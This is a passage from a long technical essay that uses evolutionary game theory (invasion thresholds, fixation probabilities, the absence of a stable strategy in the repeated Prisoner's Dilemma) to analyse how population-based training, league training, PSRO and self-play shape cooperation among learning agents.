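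In a large population this becomes the *one-third rule* of Nowak and colleagues. If two strategies are each stable against the other, weak selection favours a single mutant of one strategy replacing the other when the mutant's invasion threshold is below 1/3. Tit-for-tat satisfies the rule when its threshold is 1/18 but not when it is 1/2. In this donation game, it needs more than 2.5 rounds to satisfy the rule.

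The one-third rule only compares a mutant's chance of taking over with that of a neutral mutant, which in a population of a million succeeds once in a million attempts. The rule also assumes weak selection. For any fixed selection strength w above zero, the chance of replacing a strategy that meets the strict ESS condition falls towards zero as the population grows, because the mutant needs a longer run of luck to reach the threshold. Very small populations are also bad for tit-for-tat, because helping a partner there means helping a large part of the competition. Nowak and colleagues found that a lone reciprocator has its best chance in populations of intermediate size. A developer who copies only the top scorers applies strong selection, so the one-third rule is a poor guide to the outcome.

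Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2×2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, show that if mutation keeps supplying both strategies in a large population, the one with the lower invasion threshold is more common in the long run. The critical value is therefore 1/2 instead of 1/3. This holds for any mutation rate, provided mutations in the two directions are equally likely, and in many models for any strength of selection. In a game with an average of 2.25 rounds, tit-for-tat's threshold is 0.4, which lies between the two critical values. Weak selection therefore opposes its takeover, but tit-for-tat is still more common in the long run because defectors need 60% of the population to displace it. The population may take a very long time to switch between strategies, however. In models where only mutation is random and selection always moves towards the higher payoff,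 the wait for a switch grows exponentially with population size.

### How chance undoes cooperation

According to the table above, a lone defector has less than one chance in a billion of taking over 39 tit-for-tat agents in the ten-round game. However, defectors are far more likely to take over by an indirect route.

Suppose an agent that always cooperates appears among tit-for-tat agents. Nobody defects, so it behaves and scores exactly as they do, and its descendants take over with the neutral probability of 1/40. Over ten rounds, defectors earn 30 points from each unconditional cooperator and 3 from each tit-for-tat agent, while cooperators of both kinds earn 20 from one another. Rare defectors can therefore invade a large population once unconditional cooperators exceed 17/27 of it, or about 63%. In the two-round game, the threshold is one third. Nowak and Sigmund (1988), in *Game Dynamical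 Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit this argument to Selten and Hammerstein (1984).

After defectors take over, tit-for-tat can return by a lucky run like the one described above, and the cycle starts again. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found this cycle in a model with three strategies. The population moved from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation, then back to defection. Only defection met the strict stability condition, but the population could spend nearly all its time at tit-for-tat.

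That last result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. The 2005 model slightly reduced tit-for-tat's payoff to account for its complexity and had no errors in play. When Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, let agents make occasional mistakes in an infinitely repeated game, the same three strategies produced a population that almost always defected. After a mistake, two tit-for-tat agents retaliate in turn, which halves their payoff, while unconditional cooperators keep cooperating. Unconditional cooperators therefore no longer need chance to displace tit-for-tat, and defectors soon displace them. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports the same sequence in a population of 100 with errors. One tit-for-tat agent takes over from defectors with probability 0.013, slightly above the 0.01 expected under neutral drift,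 and tit-for-tat then gives way to unconditional cooperators.

In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) object that such three-strategy models favour cooperation from the outset, because two of the strategies cooperate and only one defects. In their own simulations with 20 agents, cooperation still evolved when they added all the other strategies that respond to the partner's last move, but somewhat less of it.

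The cycles also occur when strategies are not limited to a short list. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) represented each strategy as a machine whose internal state determines its next move, with no limit on the number of states. Mutations could add or delete a state, change the move made in it, or change a transition between states. The simulations started from unconditional defection, with matches of four rounds on average and one mutation per 10,000 offspring. Populations of 512 and 1,024 moved back and forth between high and low cooperation.

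García and van Veelen also describe how a population can leave defection without a disadvantageous strategy first spreading by chance. "Suspicious" tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner, so among defectors it always defects and is neutral. If it becomes common by chance, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner can invade, because suspicious tit-for-tat copies its cooperation and the two keep cooperating. Neutral change can therefore move a population out of defection as well as out of cooperation.

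### When there is no ESS

In these cycles, selection may keep bringing a population to cooperation without ever holding it there. One could hope that some cleverer strategy than tit-for-tat would end them by being a true ESS. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that there isn't one. (A pure strategy is one that never randomises.)

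This is partly because some sequences of moves never occur when a pure strategy plays itself. A mutant that departs from the resident only after one of those sequences plays identically to it in every match between them. The mutant therefore earns the same as the resident, but the tie-break condition requires it to earn less. Boyd and Lorberbaum's criterion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* presents alongside rival criteria, allows such mutants as long as the resident does at least as well as the mutant against every third strategy. Even so, no pure strategy meets this criterion if relationships last long enough, because a third strategy can always provoke one of the sequences that never occur in self-play and then reward whichever response the resident does not give.

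For tit-for-tat, the twin can be "tit-for-two-tats", which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and the third strategy can be suspicious tit-for-tat. Consider a match of exactly ten rounds:

| Payoff to the row player | against tit-for-tat | against tit-for-two-tats | against suspicious tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 20 | 20 | 17 |

Tit-for-tat retaliates against the suspicious agent's opening defection, and the two then take turns exploiting each other. Tit-for-two-tats ignores the defection and then cooperates with the suspicious agent for nine rounds. The more forgiving strategy therefore does better as long as mutation keeps supplying a few suspicious agents. The same argument applies to defection, so it gives reason to expect any strategy's dominance to be less permanent, but not to expect less cooperation.

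Theorists responded by proposing weaker conditions for stability. Robert Axelrod, whose computer tournaments made tit-for-tat famous, had required only the Nash condition. The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak kept the tie-break but required only that the resident do at least as well as the mutant in it. Tit-for-tat passes this test in a long enough game, and so does unconditional defection. Infinitely many strategies pass, with many different levels of cooperation, so the test is little help in predicting where a population will go. García and van Veelen consider a stronger requirement, that no neutral mutant should make it possible for another mutant to invade successfully, and report that no strategy in the repeated game meets it.

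Another response uses fixation probabilities. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call a strategy *evolutionarily robust* if no mutant replaces it with a probability above 1/N. A mutant may still drift in, but selection never helps it. They studied a family of strategies with which a player can fix a linear relation between its own long-run payoff and its partner's, whatever the partner does. The generous members of the family guarantee that

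partner's shortfall = χ × own shortfall

where both shortfalls are measured from the payoff for full cooperation and χ lies between 0 and 1. The generous player thus always bears the larger loss when cooperation fails. Under weak selection such a strategy is robust if χ is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1), or about 0.51 in a population of 100. Forgiveness therefore has a limit: a partner who spoils the cooperation must lose at least about half as much as the generous player does.

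Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations of 100 with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, starting from strategies that extort their partners. When mutants were limited to the same family of strategies, which also includes generous ones, the populations evolved to generosity. When mutants could be any strategy that remembers one round, populations spent more than 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than chance would predict. This is strong evidence that selection favours those strategies, but they occupy a tiny region of the possible strategies, so populations may still have spent most of their time elsewhere.

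### Errors can restore an ESS

Boyd and Lorberbaum's result depends on some sequences of moves never occurring. If agents sometimes make mistakes, every sequence occurs now and then, and a mutant that responds differently to any of them no longer earns exactly the same as the resident. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) shows that a pure strategy can then be an ESS if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. A modified tit-for-tat meets this condition, and so does unconditional defection.

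*Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* reaches a sharper result by requiring that every agent cooperate with a probability of at least e and at most 1 − e in every round. When e is small, exactly three strategies with a memory of one round are ESSs:

- Pavlov, which normally cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round
- Grudge, which normally cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round
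- unconditional defection

Two Grudge players rarely cooperate with each other when each has a small probability e of slipping in any round. They stop cooperating when either one slips, which happens with a probability of about 2e per round, and resume only when both slip at once, which has probability e². They therefore cooperate in only about e/2 of rounds, or 0.5% if e is 0.01. Errors make evolutionarily stable strategies possible again, but two of the three are bad outcomes, and, as before, thresholds and chance determine which one a population reaches.

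Pavlov is also called win-stay, lose-shift because it repeats a move that earned a high payoff and changes one that didn't. Let b be the benefit of cooperation and c its cost. Against a defector, Pavlov switches moves every round, so it cooperates half the time and earns −c/2 per round, while the defector earns b/2. Two Pavlov players earn b − c each, apart from the occasional error. Pavlov therefore resists defectors if b − c exceeds b/2, or equivalently if b/c is above 2. Its invasion threshold is c/(b − c), which equals one half when b/c is 3.

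This matches what Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak calculated in 2007 for large populations with rare mutations. If the only strategies are defection and win-stay, lose-shift, cooperation prevails only at ratios above 3 when selection is weak, and above about 3.6 when it is strong. If tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation are also available, the required ratio drops to 2. Tit-for-tat invades the defectors and is then displaced, so it helps the population move from defection to cooperation without becoming common. In a population of 10,000, win-stay, lose-shift accounted for 96.5% of the long-run distribution at a ratio of 2.5, and defection for 97.4% at a ratio of 1.5.

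Adding a generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten changed the second figure a great deal. At a ratio of 1.5, defection fell to 36% and the new strategy accounted for 63%. Including more strategies reduced cooperation for García and Traulsen but increased it here, so conclusions about what evolution reaches should not rest on a few hand-picked strategies.

### Frequent mutation

Most of these calculations assume mutation is so rare that each mutant takes over or disappears before the next arrives. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, dropped this assumption and found much more cooperation. With rare mutation, agents that remember one round needed a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 2 before they cooperated much. With frequent mutation, a ratio only slightly above 1 was enough, and at 1 or below cooperation has no net benefit.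 In populations of 100, the best mutation rates were 1% to 3% for strategies that respond only to the partner's last move, and 3% to 5% for those that also respond to their own.

Their smallest working model has three strategies: unconditional defection, unconditional cooperation, and a tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten. The benefit-to-cost ratio is about 1.4. When the mutation rate is below about 0.4% per update, nearly all agents defect nearly all the time. At rates between about 2.5% and 6%, most agents play the forgiving tit-for-tat and about 90% of moves are cooperative.

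Mutation helps in two ways here. In a population of defectors, it keeps adding forgiving reciprocators, so several are more likely to be present at once and pass the invasion threshold. In a population of reciprocators, it keeps adding a few defectors, which exploit unconditional cooperators more than they exploit reciprocators. This breaks the tie that let unconditional cooperators drift in. Tkadlec and colleagues checked this second effect by replacing unconditional cooperation with a duplicate of defection. Cooperation then stayed high at all sufficiently low mutation rates, which suggests that drift towards unconditional cooperation had been destroying it.

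Cooperation fell again at mutation rates above about 10%, because the best response to a population of mostly random strategies is to defect. Like lower rates of mutation, random variation in how agents behaved increased cooperation, even when their offspring did not inherit it.

The result depends on which strategies mutation produces. Tkadlec and colleagues mostly drew new strategies evenly from the whole set, so a defector's mutant offspring was as likely to be a reciprocator as any other strategy. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, replaced even mutation with other plausible patterns, in which some strategies are less likely to arise from others. Cooperation declined in both the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game with punishment. A high mutation rate helps a population cross a threshold only if the mutations produce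 reciprocators, and small changes to an agent that always defects may mostly produce other defectors.

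## How training chooses which agents to copy

Most of the models above copy agents in proportion to their fitness, so an agent with a slightly higher payoff is copied only slightly more often. Developers who train populations often copy agents by rank instead, using noisy scores and only a few dozen agents. These differences can change which strategies a population reaches, even when the game and its payoffs stay the same.

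### PBT step by step

PBT starts with a set of neural networks that differ in their initial weights and in their training settings. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Every network then goes through the same loop:

1. The network trains for a while by ordinary gradient learning, with its own settings.
2. The program measures its score.
3. If the score is poor compared with the rest of the population, the program overwrites the network's weights and settings with those of a better one.
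4. The program perturbs the copied settings, and training resumes.

Jaderberg and colleagues ran reinforcement-learning experiments with 10 to 80 agents, each training for 1 to 10 million steps between copying decisions. Under truncation selection, an agent in the bottom 20% copied one drawn at random from the top 20%. The program then multiplied each setting by 0.8 or 1.2. On a set of 3D tasks, a population of 40 averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for 40 agents that had random settings and never copied. Populations of ten or fewer gave more erratic and sometimes poorer results, while 20 to 40 agents were enough for consistent gains.

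The score used to choose which agents to copy can differ from the objective of the gradient learning. Jaderberg and colleagues, for example, selected translation models by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that gradient learning usually cannot optimise directly. In PBT, unlike in nature, a designer chooses what counts as fitness, and could even score and copy whole groups.

### Scores from games within the population

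In those experiments, an agent's score did not depend on the other agents. It did in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), where 30 agents were trained to play Capture the Flag, a team game within the video game Quake III Arena. Each agent learned by maximising its own internal reward, computed from events such as capturing a flag. PBT adjusted these internal rewards according to how often the agent's team won. The program mostly matched agents of similar skill, because agents learn little from a match whose result is predictable. The agents therefore did not meet at random, although the ESS calculations assume that they do.

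In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) used a similar method for two-a-side simulated football. They drew four players at random from a population of 32 for each match. An agent became due for replacement when its expected win rate against another chosen agent fell below 47%. A waiting period after each copy kept the population from becoming uniform too quickly.

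Both members of a football team share a win, so an agent cannot raise its score by exploiting its partner, as it can in the donation game. A win for one team is a loss for the other, so the average win rate, ignoring draws, stays at one half however well the population plays.

Even the ranking of agents can depend on which agents are in the population. Liu and colleagues compared ten previously trained teams and found three that beat one another in a cycle. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Elo, the rating system used in chess, still ranked B first and A fifth.

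### Copying by rank

Unlike the replicator equation, truncation selection uses only the order of the scores, not the size of a strategy's lead. Suppose one agent in a population of 30 has a better strategy than the rest, scores are exact, and the bottom six copy the top six in each round. The number of agents with the better strategy roughly doubles each round until they fill the top six places, then grows by six per round. The strategy takes over in about seven rounds, whether its lead is 1% or tenfold. Under proportional copying, a strategy with a constant 1% lead would take about 680 rounds to spread from one agent to 29, ignoring chance.

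Truncation does not change the invasion threshold in a game with two strategies, so tit-for-tat still needs four agents out of 40 in the ten-round game. But truncation prevents tit-for-tat from reaching that number by luck. With exact scores, a lone tit-for-tat agent comes last and disappears in the first round of selection, whereas under weak selection it took over the population 8.9% of the time.

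Noise in the scores brings some of this luck back. Jaderberg and colleagues scored an agent by its last ten episodes of play, and in one version of PBT an agent copied another only if a statistical test confirmed the difference between their scores. They also observed that agents that were lucky in exploration spread quickly. That luck is useful because the copies inherit what the agent learned, whereas luck in drawing easy opponents during scoring gives them no such benefit.

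### Mixtures that truncation destroys

Rank-based copying causes more trouble when the ESS is a mixture. Ficici and Pollack, in *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies*, study a Hawk–Dove game with these payoffs:

| Payoff to the row player | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −25 | 50 |
| Dove | 0 | 15 |

The ESS is 7/12 Hawks, or about 58%. Suppose Hawks make up 55% of the population and copies of the best half replace the worst half. Hawks are below their equilibrium share, so they outscore Doves, and the best half consists entirely of Hawks. The next generation therefore has no Doves, which are the cooperators in this game, and copying alone cannot bring them back.

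This explains simulations that David Fogel and colleagues published in the 1990s. They started populations of 60, 600 and 6,000 agents exactly at the mixture and replaced the worst half in every generation. With noise-free payoffs, the populations immediately became all Hawks. When they added noise, the two smaller populations fluctuated erratically and the largest again ended with only Hawks. Fogel and colleagues concluded that evolutionary game theory loses its predictive power in finite populations. Ficici and Pollack reply that truncation would destroy this mixture in an infinite population too.

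PBT's milder truncation also fails to settle on the mixture if all agents copy at once. In a population that starts with 50% Hawks, Hawks score higher than Doves, so when the bottom 20% of agents copy the top 20%, the share of Hawks rises to 70%. Doves then score higher, so the share of Hawks falls back to 50%, and the cycle repeats. Under proportional copying, with 26 points added to every payoff to keep fitness positive, the share of Hawks rises from 50% to 53.5%, then to 55.6%, and continues towards the mixture.

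*A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution* (Ficici, Melnik and Pollack, 2005) extended the comparison to other methods and to other simple games whose stable outcome is a mixture. Truncation, linear ranking, tournaments and two related schemes all failed to reach the mixture and instead led to cycles, chaos or resting points that are not equilibria of the game. Boltzmann selection did reach it, but only when selection was weak enough. This method copies each agent in proportion to e^(βf), where f is the agent's payoff and β sets the strength of selection.

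The methods differ close to the mixture, where the two payoffs are almost equal. Proportional copying changes the population very little there, but a method based on rank favors the better strategy as strongly as ever and overshoots. In a tournament of two, for example, the program draws two agents at random and copies the better one. If Hawks are just below 58% of the population, they score slightly higher than the other agents and make up about 83% of the next generation.

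Boltzmann selection does slow down near the mixture, but it can still overshoot. In the game above, Hawks lead Doves by 35 − 60h points when their share is h. A small deviation from the mixture is therefore multiplied in each generation by about

1 − β × 60 × (7/12) × (5/12) ≈ 1 − 14.6β

The deviation shrinks if β is below about 0.137. Above that value, it changes sign and grows in every generation.

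The original PBT may avoid some of these problems because its agents do not all copy at the same time. If they copied one at a time, and the program updated every score after each copy, the population in the 20% example would stay within about one agent of the mixture. The swings would return if the scores were out of date, or if all agents had to wait and copy together, as they do in some later versions of PBT.

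Small populations deviate much less from the ESS when agents are copied in proportion to their fitness. Ficici and Pollack drew each new generation at random, with probabilities proportional to fitness, and ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each of five population sizes. Hawks averaged 57.8% in populations of 60 and 58.3% in populations of 900, very close to the ESS. The average falls slightly short because a population takes longer to recover from too few Hawks than from too many. Single runs with 60 agents still fluctuated widely. A different sampling method, which gives each agent its expected number of copies rounded up or down, kept a population of 61 as close to the ESS as a whole number of Hawks allows.

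### When the benefit of cooperation stops mattering

Copying by rank can also make the size of cooperation's benefit irrelevant. Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2013), in *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, tested this in a donation game with *assortment*, meaning a raised chance that an agent meets others that use its own strategy. With probability r, an agent's partner uses the same strategy, and otherwise the partner is a random member of the population. Cooperation costs C and gives the partner B. Their formal analysis gives these conditions:

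| Copying rule | Cooperators invade defectors if | Defectors invade cooperators if |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to score | r > C/B | r < C/B |
| In proportion to rank | r > 1/2 | r < 1/2 |
| Equally among the top share t | r > t | r < 1 − t |
| Best of s agents drawn at random | r > 1/s | r < 1 − 1/s |

B and C appear only in the first row. Simulations with 1,000 agents agreed closely with the analysis. When copying depended only on the order of the scores, raising the benefit from 1.1 to 5 times the cost did not change the level of cooperation.

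The third row shows why. A rare cooperator among defectors meets another cooperator with probability r and then outscores nearly everybody. Otherwise it comes last. If only the top share t reproduces, each agent in that share leaves 1/t offspring on average, so a cooperator leaves r/t. Cooperators therefore spread if r > t, and a larger benefit doesn't change this threshold because it can't help an agent that is already at the top. In PBT, where the bottom 20% copy the top 20%, an agent at the top has two descendants on average and an agent at the bottom has none. A cooperator therefore has 2r descendants on average, so cooperators spread if r > 1/2, again whatever the benefit.

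However, this depends on scoring each agent by a single meeting. The version of the game that Lichocki and colleagues use adds C to every payoff, so a rare cooperator averages about rB over many meetings, while the defectors average C. If agents are ranked by these averages, all cooperators outrank all defectors when rB > C, so the condition in the first row also applies to truncation. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and r = 0.4, PBT's rule would eliminate rare cooperators if it scored agents on single meetings, but spread them if it averaged over many.

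Lichocki and colleagues found that truncation can create stable mixtures. If only the top 20% reproduce and r is between 0.2 and 0.8, cooperators and defectors can each invade the other, so both persist. This happens because agents with the same strategy get different scores, depending on whom they met. The number of meetings also explains the apparent conflict with the Hawk–Dove results. In that example every agent met every other, so all Hawks had the same score and truncation treated them alike.

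### Greedy selection

PBT scores agents on how well they perform now, so it discards agents that would have done better later. The learning rate is the standard example. Lowering it usually improves performance immediately, because the network stops making large changes and refines what it has learned. But the best schedules keep the rate high for much of training. PBT favours networks whose rate drops early, and these end up with worse solutions.

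Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured this on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test. Schedules found by PBT reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. Their fix, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. One group selects networks by current accuracy, as in ordinary PBT. The others select networks by how fast they improve once they train with the settings of the next group down the line. This raised accuracy to 76.5%. The method assumes that, of two networks with similar performance and settings, the one improving faster will end up performing better.

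In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) instead varied how often agents copy. They divided 32 agents into four groups that made copying decisions every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. A fast group could copy both the weights and the settings of a better agent in a slower group. Slow groups could copy only weights from faster groups, so that the fast groups' short-sighted settings did not spread. The table gives scores on five simulated movement tasks after a billion steps. Random search means 32 agents with random settings and no copying.

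| Task | Random search | PBT | Multiple frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

The new method performed best on all five tasks, outperforming random search by 6% to 36%. Ordinary PBT did worse than random search on four of the tasks.

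PBT's copying destroys the diversity that is commonly said to help it avoid local optima (solutions that beat everything similar to them but aren't the best available). Jaderberg and colleagues did find that larger populations were less likely to get stuck. But on Walker2D, PBT's score rose only from 3,822 after 50 million steps to 3,870 after a billion, while random search's rose from 3,309 to 7,005.

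Doulazmi and colleagues then gave all agents the same fixed settings, so copying could spread only weights. PBT still fell behind 32 independent agents on some tasks, though it beat them on HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Since poor settings could not be the cause, they attribute the failures to lost diversity. PBT mostly beat random search when it copied less often, so copying is useful if agents have enough time between copies to develop differently. They need this time even if the population starts out diverse.

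Both repairs help agents that learn slowly, but neither lowers an invasion threshold. An agent's score in these tests did not depend on other agents. A lone tit-for-tat agent among fixed defectors scores badly no matter how long the program waits before comparing agents.

### Leagues and best responses

When strategies beat one another in a circle, as the three football teams did, an agent that improves against its current opponents may start losing to earlier ones. League training is meant to prevent this by keeping past agents as opponents. The best-known example is AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached the top tier of human play in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. Its main agents trained against themselves and past members of the league, playing more often against those that still beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or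 in the league as a whole.

An exploiter resembles a mutant that the designer has trained to invade, but it can win matches against residents without being able to invade their population. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a defector earns 3 and its partner earns −1, so the defector wins the match. It still cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat agents, because they each earn 20 when they play one another. A league that counted wins would treat tit-for-tat as exploitable even though it resists defectors. To test for invasion, the league would have to compare the exploiter's total payoff with what the residents earn among themselves.

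League training has no general proof of convergence. It borrows from fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past behaviour. Fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but a league of neural networks only approximates it.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) have a firmer basis in an older algorithm called double oracle, which *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) describes. Double oracle keeps a list of strategies for each player and repeats three steps:

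1. Find a Nash equilibrium of the small game in which players may use only the strategies on their lists.
2. For each player, find the best response to that equilibrium among all possible strategies.
3. Add these responses to the lists, and stop when neither is new.

PSRO uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response, and estimates the payoffs of the small game by having the agents play one another. It never removes a strategy from the lists. Because it calculates how often to use each strategy instead of copying agents, it can represent a mixture that truncation would destroy.

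Double oracle always finishes in a game with finitely many pure strategies, because every round before the last adds at least one new pure strategy. It ends at a Nash equilibrium of the full game, but *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) shows that the number of rounds can be exponential.

*Online Double Oracle* (2021) proves that if every response is within ε of the best one, the algorithm reaches a point at which no player can gain more than ε by switching. With neural networks, ε is usually unknown. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) approximates one of its two best-response steps, so it claims only an approximate equilibrium based on estimated payoffs.

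None of these guarantees determines which equilibrium the algorithm finds when there are several. In the ten-round game with only tit-for-tat and unconditional defection, each strategy is the best response to itself, so the algorithm stops in its first round at defection if both lists start with defection, and at tit-for-tat if both start with tit-for-tat. Adding best responses does not move a population of defectors across the invasion threshold, because tit-for-tat is never a best response to defection.

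## How training changes the agents it copies

Selection can only spread strategies that already exist. Tit-for-tat cannot spread among defectors until something turns a defector into a reciprocator, however the program chooses which agents to copy. In biology, mutation makes that change. Models usually assume that mutations are random, rare and small, and that each one first appears in a single individual. Bovier (2019), in *Stochastic Models for Adaptive Dynamics*, starts from individual births, deaths and mutations, then derives evolution by small steps in the limit where the population becomes very large and the rate and size of mutations shrink towards zero. Bovier considers these limits reasonable in many biological situations, though not all.

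Agents in training change in four main ways:

- A gradient step calculates how the score depends on each weight of a neural network, then moves all the weights in the direction that improves it.
- Random noise added to the weights is the closest counterpart of mutation.
- PBT perturbs settings such as the learning rate. This changes how an agent learns, so it affects behaviour only through later learning.
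- A language model can rewrite an agent's code or prompt, often after reading a record of its matches.

PBT also passes on what an agent has learned, since each copy starts with the agent's trained weights, whereas animals do not pass on learned skills in their genes. Because PBT agents train for so long between copying decisions, most of the change along a line of descent comes from gradient learning, and the direction of that learning matters more than the random perturbations.

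### Self-play follows the selection gradient

Suppose again that an agent's strategy is a single number, and let E(y, x) be the payoff to an agent that uses y against one that uses x. In a large population of residents at x, a rare mutant's advantage is E(y, x) − E(x, x). The second term does not contain y, so the selection gradient is

D(x) = ∂E(y, x)/∂y, taken at y = x

In self-play, the learning algorithm holds the opposing copy fixed, calculates how changing the agent's parameter would affect the agent's own score, and adjusts the parameter in the direction that raises that score. This is the same derivative at the same point. Using experience from both sides of the match makes no difference, as long as the algorithm credits each side's actions only with that side's score.

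The result is different if the algorithm changes both copies together or credits them with their joint score. In the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, an agent that cooperates with probability x earns an average of 2x against a copy of itself. If both copies change together, raising x increases the payoff at a rate of 2, so training leads to full cooperation. If the opponent stays fixed, raising x reduces the payoff at a rate of 1, so training leads to full defection. Plain self-play and selection among individuals both follow this second gradient.

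Plain self-play therefore moves away from an unreachable ESS, just as a biological population would. In the earlier dishonesty game with k = 3, a slightly dishonest agent would train itself to become fully dishonest.

### Learners with separate weights

Agents that do not share weights can also miss an equilibrium. In *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) studied any number of agents that each follow the gradient of their own cost. At a local Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by slightly changing its own strategy. Some of these equilibria are strict saddles, which attract learners from some directions and repel them in others. They proved that if costs are smooth and steps are small enough, the starting points that lead to a strict saddle have measure zero, so a random start will almost surely miss it, even one drawn from a tiny region around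 the equilibrium. The result also holds for noisy gradient estimates, under mild conditions on the noise.

A simple case connects this theorem to the selection gradient. Let two learners play a symmetric game near an ESS, at distances d₁ and d₂ from it. To first order, they move at these rates:

- first learner: −c d₁ + m d₂
- second learner: −c d₂ + m d₁

Here c measures how sharply a deviation hurts the agent that makes it. It is positive at an ordinary ESS, and zero in games such as Hawk–Dove where an agent's payoff is linear in its own strategy. m measures how strongly one agent's deviation encourages the other to deviate in the same direction. Adding and subtracting the two lines shows that the sum of the distances grows at rate m − c, and their difference at rate −(m + c). If one network plays both sides, the difference is always zero, so only the first rate matters.

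| Effect of a partner's deviation | One shared network | Two separate learners |
|---|---|---|
| m > c | leaves the ESS | leave the ESS in the same direction |
| m between −c and c | converges | converge |
| m < −c | converges | leave the ESS in opposite directions |

The first row shows the unreachable ESS. In the dishonesty game, c = 2 and m = k, so two separate learners abandon honesty at k = 2, the same threshold as for a population evolving by small steps.

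Hawk–Dove belongs in the last row, since c is 0 and m is −2. A single network that plays itself settles at the even mixture, while two separate networks diverge until one always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove. Hawk then gets 2 and Dove gets 0, so their average payoff is 1, twice what the mixture gives. Sharing weights can therefore change the outcome even when the payoffs stay the same.

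Mazumdar and colleagues also proved that this problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, where every Nash equilibrium at which each player's own cost curves upward attracts gradient learners that start close to it. In the symmetric case above, m is always zero. Takada and Kigami had found a similar result for species with completely opposed interests. Two-player StarCraft and football matches between two teams are zero-sum, so good results from self-play in such games are weak evidence about games in which agents can gain by cooperating.

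Mazumdar and colleagues measured how often the same problem occurs in linear-quadratic games, in which two controllers steer the same simple system and each minimises its own cost. They drew 1,000 random systems for each combination of cost settings, computed the Nash equilibrium and checked its stability. For the worst combination, the equilibrium was a strict saddle in about 25% of the games. In those games, policy-gradient learning, the standard way to train such controllers from experience, would almost surely fail to converge to the equilibrium.

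### Small random mutations do the same

One might hope that random mutation would find strategies that gradient learning misses. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, showed that small mutations offer little hope of this. They analysed a single network under a simple procedure:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
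2. If the loss does not rise, keep the new weights.
3. If the loss rises by ΔU, keep them with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise restore the old ones.

The number β sets how strictly the procedure rejects harmful mutations. When σ is small, the average change in the weights is

−(βσ²/2) × (gradient of the loss)

This is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise. If the procedure rejects every harmful mutation, the average step still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the gradient is.

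Whitelam and colleagues tested this on a network with 7,489 parameters that learned a sine curve. Individual runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 100 runs almost matched it. With larger mutations, the average no longer matched that path. Networks could still learn if the mutations were not too large, but very large ones prevented learning in any reasonable time.

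The proof assumes a loss that depends only on the network itself. In a game, the loss is the negative of the agent's payoff against the current residents, so it changes whenever they do. But at each step, the small mutations that survive still point, on average, along the selection gradient. Replacing gradient learning with small random mutations therefore does not make an unreachable ESS reachable.

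### When every copy changes at once

An evolutionarily stable strategy resists a mutant only because the residents around the mutant have not changed. When one network controls every agent, an update changes all of them, so no unchanged residents remain to outscore the new version.

When agents share weights, a noisy update that makes a fully honest network slightly dishonest changes every agent at once. In a biological population, a single dishonest individual would lose to its honest neighbours, but here the neighbours have become slightly dishonest too, so resistance to rare mutants gives no protection. The next gradient is computed in this new population, and it leads back to honesty only if honesty is convergence stable.

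Keeping the old version and testing the new one against it restores some of the protection. At a strict ESS, all alternatives score worse against the old version than it scores against itself, so an accurate test would reject them all. PBT populations lie in between, because each agent has its own weights and an update changes only one of perhaps 30.

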